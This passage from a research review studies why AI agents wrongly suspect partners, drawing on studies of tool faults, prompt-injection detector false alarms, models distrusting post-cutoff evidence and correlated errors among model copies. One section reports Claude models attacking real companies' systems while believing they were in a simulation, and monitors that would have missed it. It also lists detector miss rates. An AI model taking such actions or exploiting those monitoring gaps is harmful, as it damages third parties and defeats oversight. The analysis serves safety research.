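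*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports an even sharper drop. Seven models succeeded on 98% of ordinary tasks but on only 46% when the returned evidence was noisy, incomplete or contradictory. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 57% of these. The failure rates overstate how often models misread evidence, because a task counted as a success only if the model gave the expected answer, so an agent that said it could not tell would have failed. A person checked 60 examples of the hardest type of task, in which evidence was missing, and thought that 19 did not contain enough information to recover the answer.

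In other cases the agent reads the record correctly, but the record is wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) examines databases that ignore part of a request and return a plausible number. Suppose A asks how many late deliveries B has made, and the database ignores the supplier's name. A receives the total for all its suppliers and blames B for every late delivery. Among 15 public research databases, Dip and colleagues found one count that was 691 times too large because of a misnamed filter.

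Three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong counts in 70.2% of the faulty runs, and seven open models did so in 74.0%. A person shown the same number would probably have believed it too. Even when warned that the result had failed a check, the open models were wrong 70.1% of the time. They stated less confidence but usually still gave a number. When the prompt also allowed them to answer that the count could not be determined, the error rate fell to 18.2%, and it fell to 1.7% when the software running the tools withheld the suspect number. A purchasing agent that must choose between "cheated" and "did not cheat" might likewise pick one even when its evidence is unreliable.

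None of these benchmarks includes a partner for the agent to accuse, and developers have since released stronger models than those tested. The results still help show what a false-alarm rate might depend on. As an invented example, suppose that tool faults affect 1% of B's honest deliveries and that A misreports 17.3% of the faulty results. If half of those misreports make B look worse, and A treats each of them as cheating, this source alone produces a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. That is just under the 0.096% limit from the earlier calculation, where 1% of acts were hostile and wrongful retaliation was counted as ten times as bad as a miss. The other half of the misreports would make B look better, so they could hide real cheating.

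### Intrusions by models that were told they were in a simulation

A model that misreads its surroundings can itself look hostile. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

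| Model | What the victim could have seen | How the model explained its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | An intruder took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | The company was real, but it shared the fictional target's name and so belonged to the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A malicious software package ran on 15 systems, and an intruder used one company's stolen credentials | The internet it had reached was simulated |
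| An internal research model | An intruder broke in through well-known weaknesses after scanning about 9,000 targets | The internet was a replica, until the model realised that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic later found a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July it had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said.

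Mythos 5 noticed early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged (Gemini 3 has also disbelieved a correct date). When security scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic showed the same tool outputs, one at a time, to other copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the transcript, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that an early conclusion can distort how a model interprets later observations.

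Mythos 5's false belief does not fully excuse its attacks, however. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond finishing the exercise.

A company that caught one of these intrusions would have been right to call it an attack and shut the intruder out. Its likely mistake would have been to assume that a criminal or a competitor wanted its data. Asking Anthropic would not have cleared this up quickly, because the first three incidents began in April and Anthropic discovered them only in late July. Until then, it could have sincerely denied involvement. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*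 (Nolan, 2026) reports a security researcher's concern that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents. That count is a poor measure of how likely a model is to attack a real system by mistake, because the search covered many kinds of transcript and most models presumably had no opportunity to do so. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic designed this test to reproduce the conditions that led to the attack, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work.

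The case also weakens the check suggested by the experiments with planted accidents, in which A compares B's explanation with a log of what B had decided beforehand. A log of Mythos 5's reasoning would have supported an innocent explanation, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that its automatic monitors for reckless reasoning would have missed the attack for the same reason. A victim would also have needed to see the evidence available to the model to judge the excuse, and much of it indicated that the model was on the real internet.

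## Tests of false suspicion under changed conditions

An agent can read every record correctly and still suspect an innocent partner if it learned to recognise cheating under conditions that no longer hold. Suppose that most cheating suppliers in Agent A's training data blamed late deliveries on "unforeseen circumstances", while honest suppliers usually named a cause. A learns to associate the phrase with cheating. If Agent B's carrier puts that phrase in every notice, A will suspect B each time a lorry breaks down.

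Training encourages such shortcuts. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, explain why for guard models, which label messages to or from a language model as safe or unsafe. Training usually rewards a guard model only for giving the right label, so the model can rely on any feature that separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones, without accounting for the rest of the text. In one prompt about a fictional person's credit card, the words "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving them to another part of the prompt could reverse it.

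### New inputs, new base rates and new meanings

Conditions can change when an agent receives a new kind of input. Agent A may have learned from emails that people wrote, and then agent B's firm switches to a carrier that sends notices made up of field names and codes. A notice reading "status: HOLD, party: SHIPPER" may mean only that the carrier is waiting for a form, but A could take it as proof that B held the goods back.

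Base rates can change even if every notice looks familiar. In the earlier invented example, A caught 40 of 50 cheats and accused 95 of 950 honest suppliers, so 30% of its accusations were right. Suppose a port strike multiplies the honest delays by ten. A still catches 40 cheats and its false-alarm rate is still 10%, but it now accuses 950 honest suppliers, so only 4% of its accusations are right.

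The same phrase can also change meaning. "Stock reallocated" might once have been the usual euphemism for selling to a higher bidder. If the government then orders bearing makers to supply hospitals first, an honest supplier will write the same thing.

Security tools already have to judge instructions by their context. An instruction in a tool's output often signals prompt injection, but *RAISED* (2026) points out that it can be legitimate, as when a website asks the agent to enter a code sent to its inbox. *AgentWatcher* (2026), which monitors agents for injections, therefore checks instructions against the user's task. If the user asked the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in Alice's email count as harmless. This rule prevents some false alarms, but it would miss an attack by someone who had taken over Alice's account.

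Each kind of change needs a different fix. More varied training examples can prepare A for a new carrier's format. If A knows the new base rate, it can correct for it with Bayes' rule, without retraining. But once a phrase has changed its meaning, training on the old examples makes A misread it.

### False alarms on harmless tool outputs

Much of the evidence on false alarms under changed conditions comes from prompt-injection detectors, small classifiers that screen text before an agent reads it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on simulated tasks from AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel and banking, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model and recorded what the tools returned. Nobody had planted an attack, so every flag was a false alarm. Liu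 also ran the detectors on ordinary emails, educational web pages and software README files.

The table shows seven of the detectors at their default settings. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's tool outputs.

| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
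| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The rates on tool outputs range from 0% to over 90%. The highest rate has little to do with changed conditions, because JasperLS, which produced it, also flagged almost all ordinary text. Changed conditions had a clearer effect on ProtectAI v2, which flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. Qualifire Sentinel, by contrast, did much better on tool outputs than on ordinary text.

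The flagged outputs contained no instructions. In one banking task, PIGuard gave the highest possible attack score to a tool output whose only field was "Password updated."

ProtectAI v2's good record did not carry over, probably because tool outputs look different from prose. They consist of field names, brackets and short values, and the detector's documentation mentions no training on such text. Liu's other tests support this explanation. ProtectAI v2 flagged 9.8% of README files, which are full of tables and links, but only 4.2% after Liu removed the formatting. When Liu removed the field names from a set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and the detector still caught about as many attacks. Another detector, Sheltron, accepts a label giving the source of a text. It flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs when they were labeled "other", but only 4.4%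 when they were labeled as coming from a tool.

Even a moderate false-alarm rate per tool output can stop most tasks, because a single flag stops a task. AgentDojo tasks involve about 3.5 tool outputs on average. At a false-alarm rate of 30.1% per output, the earlier formula for cumulative risk predicts that about 71% of tasks would be stopped, close to the 69.1% that Liu measured. For ProtectAI v2 on τ-bench, the formula predicts 92%, but the actual figure was 80.3%, partly because tasks differ in length and perhaps because false alarms cluster in the same tasks. A purchasing agent would face the same problem if it screened a confirmation, an invoice and several tracking entries for every shipment.

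Detectors that raised few false alarms on one of the two sets of agent tasks usually raised few on the other. A firm could therefore learn a good deal by running a detector on its own harmless records before deploying it, and would learn much less by testing it on ordinary emails.

### Harmless text that mentions attacks

The format of tool outputs confuses some detectors, and vocabulary can too. PIGuard's developers built NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, to measure how often detectors react to the words alone. They also trained PIGuard to avoid this error, but it still flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. Training it to ignore trigger words did not prepare it for an unfamiliar format.

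NotInject's prompts are artificial, and its developers warned that it may underestimate false alarms on realistic text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) added 872 harmless prompts on topics such as security or system prompts, selected from public collections of conversations and instructions. It also used 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks.

On ordinary test data, the best detector that Shire and Kim trained scored 0.988 on F1 (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) and flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of the specially written ones. In one training run, it gave about a third of the harmless prompts in the combined set an attack probability of at least 90%.

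Raising the alarm threshold therefore helped only a little. With the F1 score kept at 0.95 or higher, the detector's lowest false-alarm rate on the public prompts averaged 23%. A simple list of suspicious phrases found only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data but flagged 23% of the harmless security-related prompts, which shows how much the vocabulary matters.

Shire and Kim found similar problems with new subjects and formats. A detector based on word frequencies flagged 25% of harmless texts from the European Court of Human Rights, but no medical texts and about 1% of financial ones. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless security-related prompts in a data format, padded them with other text or put an official-looking heading in front of them, their best detector flagged 81%. It had flagged 38% of the full set those prompts came from.

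Adding more harmless examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on the specially written prompts, but many remained on the public ones. The added examples resembled the written prompts, and Shire and Kim did not test whether examples resembling the public ones would work better. Similarly, if a firm trained A on honest excuses invented by its own staff, A could do well in the firm's tests and still wrongly accuse real suppliers.

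### What the quieter detectors miss

A detector may raise few false alarms because it distinguishes attacks from harmless text or because it flags very little. To separate these two explanations, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts, then counted the attacks it caught. The table includes a third test, BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

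| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

Horizon-Labs had almost no false alarms on tool outputs and caught most attacks hidden in them, so reducing one type of error doesn't have to increase the other. Its developers trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses. But it missed most of the BIPIA attacks. PIGuard did well on those because its training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA. Instructions to do an unrelated task were especially hard to catch. PIGuard caught 93% of them, while no other detector caught more than 39%. The tests used fixed attacks from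 public collections, and an attacker who studied a particular detector would probably get more past it.

A detector's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the test. In Liu's experiment, Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6% of harmless tool outputs and caught more than half of the attacks on both sets of agent tasks. In Shire and Kim's tests, the detector at its default setting flagged 15% of the harmless security-related prompts and caught only 37% of ordinary attacks.

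Even a perfect record on harmless text might not justify severe retaliation. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of τ-bench's 1,533 harmless outputs, but if those were a random sample, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.2%, roughly twice the 0.096% limit in the earlier example where wrongful retaliation was ten times as bad as a miss.

### True evidence that looks forged

A language model's training data ends at a cutoff date, so the model can mistake true reports of later events for inventions. BusinessGhana reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. Its training data ended in 2024, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and listed supposed "dead giveaways" in the images.

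Karpathy then realised that he had not switched on the model's search tool. Once he did, Gemini 3 checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised. Until then, it had dismissed the additional evidence he gave it as fake. If A made the same mistake, it could respond to a genuine delivery receipt from B by accusing B of forgery as well as theft.

Another user's account from the same month, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, describes the model editing a nonfiction newsletter about AI. Its instructions gave the correct date, but in its reasoning it treated 2025 as an imagined future and the newsletter as fiction, though it accused nobody this time. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid, ChatGPT denied that the capture had happened, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Marcus adds in *Why ChatGPT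 can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT blamed the supposed confusion partly on "social media misinformation".

These stories can't show how common the problem is, but researchers have tested something close to it. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked models whether citations referred to real papers. They note that calling a citation fabricated amounts to accusing a named author. GPT-5.1 called 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 fabricated, and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, which many of the models had never seen. Seven other models wrongly flagged roughly 60% to 89% of the newer papers.

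Two models from 2026 had similar false-alarm rates on the older and newer papers. In May, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 12.7% on the older papers and 12.0% on the newer ones, and Claude Opus 4.7's was 7.2% and 7.3%. The models may have become better at judging unfamiliar papers, or they may have seen more of these papers in training. Kim and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test on the older papers in September, the rates had risen to 16.1% and 15.4%, although the models had the same names. A false-alarm rate can therefore change even when an operator's partners and records have not.

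Search resolved Gemini 3's mistake, but looking up citations raised Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate from 12.7% to 43.1%. This happened because Sonnet tended to flag a paper as soon as one database had no record of it, even though no single database covers every paper. A model in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026) also took missing evidence as proof that a story was false. Another model in that study, which judged videos only by their content, called a real construction accident fake because the injury seemed "highly improbable".

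Reminding the models of their training cutoff reduced false accusations in the citation test, mostly because the models said more often that they were uncertain. A similar answer could let A wait for more information instead of punishing B. But the low base rate would remain a problem. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of citations are fabricated, even the best models would be right in only one of every six to ten accusations.

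Prompting a model to check what it reads doesn't necessarily make it better at distinguishing true from false. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models on true and false passages about events after their training cutoffs. In one version, the prompt told the models to check whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or decline to answer.

| Model | Correct answers from true passages: normal prompt | With checking | False answers from false passages: normal prompt | With checking |
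|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 78.0% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82.0% | 62.5% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 56.0% | 71.6% | 60.9% |
| o4-mini | 86.2% | 83.7% | 80.5% | 94.2% |

GPT-5.1 made less use of true passages and accepted almost as many false ones as before. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted more of the false passages but lost even more correct answers. The prompt also told the models to prefer the passage to their own knowledge, so checking was not the only change. These models are fairly old, and neither this test nor the citation test included Claude Opus 5 or the GPT-5.6 models. The recent evidence therefore suggests that some 2026 models are much less prone to Gemini 3's mistake, but it does not show that the newest ones avoid it.

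### From a flagged text to a blamed partner

These figures describe detectors, which are narrow classifiers that label a piece of text, so they don't measure how often an agent would blame another agent. A detector doesn't determine who wrote the text, whether the writer meant harm or what to do about it, and it usually has no information about the sender's past conduct. A full agent could use such information to dismiss a false alarm, or it could treat the alarm as proof and look for more signs of guilt.

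Liu also tested two small language models as judges, which is somewhat closer to what an agent does. The judges received the user's request and each tool output, and decided whether the output was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. They flagged 4.4% and 5.4% of τ-bench's harmless outputs, enough to stop 9.0% and 9.6% of the tasks. These rates are far lower than ProtectAI v2's but higher than Horizon-Labs's. However, the judges did not have to identify who was responsible, and both models are old.

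*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested full agents and found that false warnings in untrusted content could make them withhold legitimate actions. Prompts that told them to put caution first could make this worse. An agent that withholds a payment for this reason could harm a partner it does not suspect, and the partner would see only that the money had not arrived.

A detector can also mislead A indirectly, by misclassifying B's honest notice about its broken lorry as an attack and discarding it. A may then hold B's apparent silence against B, as it might if a spam filter had caught the notice.

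## Measurements of shared errors among copies of one model

When copies of one model make the same error, the harm depends on how the copies are related to one another.

### Advisers, opponents and strangers

An agent may consult several copies of its own model before accusing another agent. Suppose Agent A shows Agent B's late notice to three copies and accuses B only if at least two of them judge the notice hostile. The vote protects B if the copies err on different notices, but it adds little protection over asking one copy if they err on the same ones.

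Copies may also be on opposite sides of a dispute, since both manufacturers may have bought their agents from the same developer. If the model is too quick to see hostility, A treats B's broken lorry as cheating, B treats A's withheld castings as an unprovoked attack, and neither forgives. Mahadew and Shock's intention-reading agents had a related problem, as their cooperation collapsed against a copy but not against tit-for-tat. A shared error can also prevent a feud. If both agents misread the same tracking entry and conclude that B's bearings are late, they agree about who is at fault. A contrite B would then accept a week of punishment, which would end the dispute. B would not accept the punishment if only A had misread the entry.

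Many copies of one model may work for unconnected firms, each with its own partners. If the model misreads one carrier's "HOLD" code, a supplier that uses that carrier could lose every customer that uses the model.

### Different models often choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of several hundred models. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on Stanford's public leaderboard, HELM, and 349 on a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

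Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Questions | Agreement expected from random wrong answers | Average agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

After adjusting for accuracy and other features, models from the same developer agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. These associations don't establish a cause. Models from one developer may share training data and methods. Accurate models may mostly fail on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't rule this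 out.

Their measure is also of little use for judgements of intent, because two readers that are both wrong always agree if the only possible answers are "hostile" and "harmless". B needs to know how often both are wrong about the same notice.

Models can get the same questions wrong simply because those questions are hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data, adjusting for question difficulty. The excess correlation shrank considerably, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But this adjustment can also hide a real link between models, because a blind spot shared by every model in the sample looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other developers.

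The reason three readers misjudged B's notice matters to A's designer, though not to B. If the notice would mislead any reader, the remedy is better evidence, but if the error is specific to one model, the remedy might be to use a different model.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, which resembles the case of many copies working for unconnected firms. Twenty firms hiring for the same job each interviewed the quarter of applicants that their model ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used a single model's ranking, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter. Some of those applicants were unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake. In a version where each firm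 filled one post, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because several firms wanted the same people. Similarly, suppliers that A's model trusts could gain from its mistake about B.

### A correlation of 0.77 among forecasters

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how strongly forecasting errors correlate between different models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research.

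The real gap between models and people may be smaller than the gap between these numbers. Every forecaster's error on a question is measured against the same outcome, which alone makes the errors correlate. If one person answers 40% to every question and another answers 60%, their errors correlate perfectly, although neither has learned anything from the other. Spiro also took the human range from other work rather than measuring it on the same questions. The 0.77 is for three different models, all now old, so it doesn't directly measure how much copies of one model share errors.

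Other tests of different models found less overlap. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models work out how prediction-market questions had been settled. Their errors correlated at 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models check the work of other agents. Their sets of errors overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. For comparison, the errors of two independent checkers that were each wrong 30% of the time would overlap by about 18%.

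### Copies that misread the same player

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) reports the measurement closest to A's problem, a test of whether copies of one model misunderstand the same partner. The test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. Each player secretly followed one of two conventions. In one, a colour hint meant "play this card" and a number hint meant "keep these"; in the other, the meanings were reversed. The models read transcripts of the opening rounds of 250 games and named each player's convention. The table covers only players who had received a hint, because the transcripts contained no evidence about the others.

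| Model | One copy wrong | All three copies wrong | All three wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% |

The better models made far fewer errors, but copies of the same model mostly made them about the same players. Three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent readers. Some transcripts misled everyone, and even teams of different Claude models failed together 7.5% of the time. People reading the same difficult material also err together more often than chance predicts. Copies of Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as case difficulty and the model's accuracy would predict.

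Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) when reasoning at its highest effort setting, but it was no more accurate about these players and its copies were no more independent.

When a player received no hint, most copies chose whichever convention the prompt listed first. Opus 5.5 did so in 89% of its answers at the normal setting. If A's prompt listed "supplier cheated" before "honest delay", several copies might agree on the accusation only because it came first.

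### Why independent draws can still fail together

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, ran several small models on the same questions 30 to 100 times each and checked whether certain questions tended to be answered right or wrong together in the same run. When the models drew each answer independently, no such pattern appeared in any of the 12 experiments, which seems at first to contradict the results above. The pattern did appear when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that determines the chance element in a model's answers) or the same worked examples in the prompt.

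Ali's test compares answers to different questions, while A needs to know whether copies get the same question wrong. Suppose A's model misreads one carrier's notices 90% of the time and everyone else's 1% of the time. Two copies that read the same notice from that carrier will both be wrong 81% of the time, even though they answer independently. Ali's test would miss these shared errors, because an unlucky answer about one notice doesn't make an unlucky answer about the next one more likely.

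Beaumaster and Schrater express this as a general formula. If p is the chance that a copy misjudges a particular case, the chance that n copies all misjudge it is pⁿ, and the overall rate of joint failure is the average of pⁿ across all cases. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time would get the same score on an accuracy test, but their copies could fail together at very different rates. If one model has a 10% chance of error on every notice, three copies all err 0.1% of the time. If the other always misreads a tenth of the notices and never misreads the rest, three copies all err 10% of the time.

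The patterns Ali found suggest a different risk. An agent usually reads all its notices with the same prompt. If the examples in A's prompt mostly show dishonest suppliers, A may lean towards suspicion in every case, so its errors would not be independent across notices. One of the models, Llama-3-8B, did something similar when it copied the answer letters of the examples it was given. The finding of no pattern in independent draws is less certain, because the models had at most 8 billion parameters and the test would usually have missed a link that affected only a few questions.

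### What shared false alarms do to a vote

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a simple formula for correlated errors. With probability ρ, all readers share one draw, so either all of them err or none does. Otherwise they err independently. If each reader errs with probability p, the chance that the whole group errs is

ρp + (1 − ρ) × (the chance that independent readers would err)

Suppose each reader has a false-alarm rate of 2% and ρ is 0.77, a value taken from Spiro's forecasters only for illustration. The table shows what happens when a partner has done nothing wrong.

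| Event | Independent errors | Shared draw with probability 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three advisers raises a false alarm | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| At least two of three advisers do | 0.12% | 1.57% |
| All three advisers do | 0.0008% | 1.54% |
| Two copies on opposite sides both do | 0.04% | 1.55% |
| All ten customers of one supplier do | practically 0% | 1.54% |

A majority vote would cut the false-alarm rate by 94% if the copies' errors were independent, but with shared errors it cuts the rate by about a fifth. Adding copies hardly helps, because even a thousand would leave the 1.54% that comes from the shared draw. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) finds a similar limit on how much an agent can learn from advisers that share a model. The formula in *The Six Sigma Agent* gives an error rate of almost 5% for eleven agents that each have a 5% error rate and whose errors have a correlation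 of 0.99, although the paper concludes that such a group would make only 3.4 errors per million.

Sharing errors is an advantage if a single alarm is enough to trigger punishment. A contract that seized B's deposit whenever any of three advisers objected would misfire half as often if the advisers shared their errors. Beaumaster and Schrater prove more generally that shared errors do less harm than independent ones when one mistake is enough to cause damage, and more when several readers must fail together.

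When copies are on opposite sides, shared errors make disputes rarer but harder to settle. The chance that at least one side makes a false accusation is 2.5%, compared with 4.0% if their errors were independent. But both sides accuse each other in 63% of those disputes, compared with 1% for independent errors, so often neither side thinks it should apologise.

Fitting the formula to the Hanabi results gives a ρ of about 0.78 for Opus 5.5 and 0.43 for GPT-5.4-mini. Spiro's figure of 0.77 is therefore plausible for copies of a strong model reading the same evidence. But the copies in the Hanabi results were interpreting hints in a card game and were wrong far more than 2% of the time, so the match is probably a coincidence.

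### Whether copies can anticipate each other's mistakes

Running on the same model might also help agents A and B. A could ask what it would have done in B's place, and B could guess how A might misread a notice. Researchers have tested parts of this idea.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play single-round prisoner's dilemma games. When told nothing about similarity, eight of them defected almost every time. The researchers then told each model how similar it was to the other player. As the stated similarity rose from 0% to 100%, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating. Many reasoned that a similar player would probably cooperate if they did. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher levels.

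The models were not good at judging whether the similarity was real. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores based on random dice rolls or coin tosses. When models read another model's reasoning and rated the similarity, they often rated it much higher than a comparison of the answers justified. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by claiming to be a copy of A.

Kundu and colleagues point out that two agents with the same base model are exact copies only if they also have the same numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. A and B have different owners, so their instructions will differ. In experiments by Pal and colleagues, adding one sentence about maximising points made Claude Sonnet 4 defect every time. So A can't conclude that B is honest just because A would have been honest in B's place.

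Telling models that they face a copy can make them worse at coordinating. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which it is. The first player can switch on a light without losing points, but the players haven't agreed what the light means. The first player can also give up 5 points to remove a wall, which lets the second player see the animal and guarantees both a net gain of 5 points. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was an identical instance of itself. In the remaining cases, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information. Gemini 3 Pro did better with itself because it consistently used the light to mean "cat".

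In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model had to choose targets simultaneously without communicating. When both needed to choose the same target, each predicted the other's choice more than 90% of the time. When they needed to choose different targets, they were right only about 30% of the time, because each copy used the same reasoning to try to avoid the other. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models from the same family coordinated better without communication. Two feuding copies might both choose next Monday to resume shipping, but find it harder to settle which of them should apologise.

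An agent would also need to know its own weaknesses to anticipate a copy's mistakes. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour no better when they read their own record than when they read another model's. Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model, predicted their behaviour from the same records better than they did. These experiments test cooperation, coordination and self-knowledge separately, and none included a planted accident to test whether one copy could recognise that the other had mistaken the accident for an attack.

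### Different prompts, memories and positions

Copies in real use are less alike than copies in most of these tests, but changing the prompt doesn't reliably make their errors independent. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gave copies different roles, such as sceptic and advocate. The correlation between the sceptic's errors and the advocate's ranged from 0.29 to 0.98, depending on the set of questions. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), separate sessions of one model that reviewed the same work shared 52% to 62% of the problems they reported. Giving the model a different context left the overlap at about 60%, while using a different model lowered it to between 37% and 46%.

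Memory can matter more than shared weights. Anthropic's fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 recognised a real target more readily than the original, which had the same weights but had already decided that everything was a simulation. A could therefore get a more useful second opinion from a copy that sees only B's notice than from one that also sees A's suspicions. Letting advisers talk to one another may undo this benefit. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that debating, or passing answers along a chain, often made agents more likely to succeed or fail together.

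Opposing agents differ most because they have different evidence and interests. B knows whether it ordered the shipment, so it is unlikely to share A's mistaken belief that B sold the bearings elsewhere. The agents are also judging different acts, as A is asking about the missing bearings and B about the withheld castings. The figure of 1.55% for two opposed copies may therefore be too high, even if copies that advise one agent share most of their errors.

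### Shared errors about hostility

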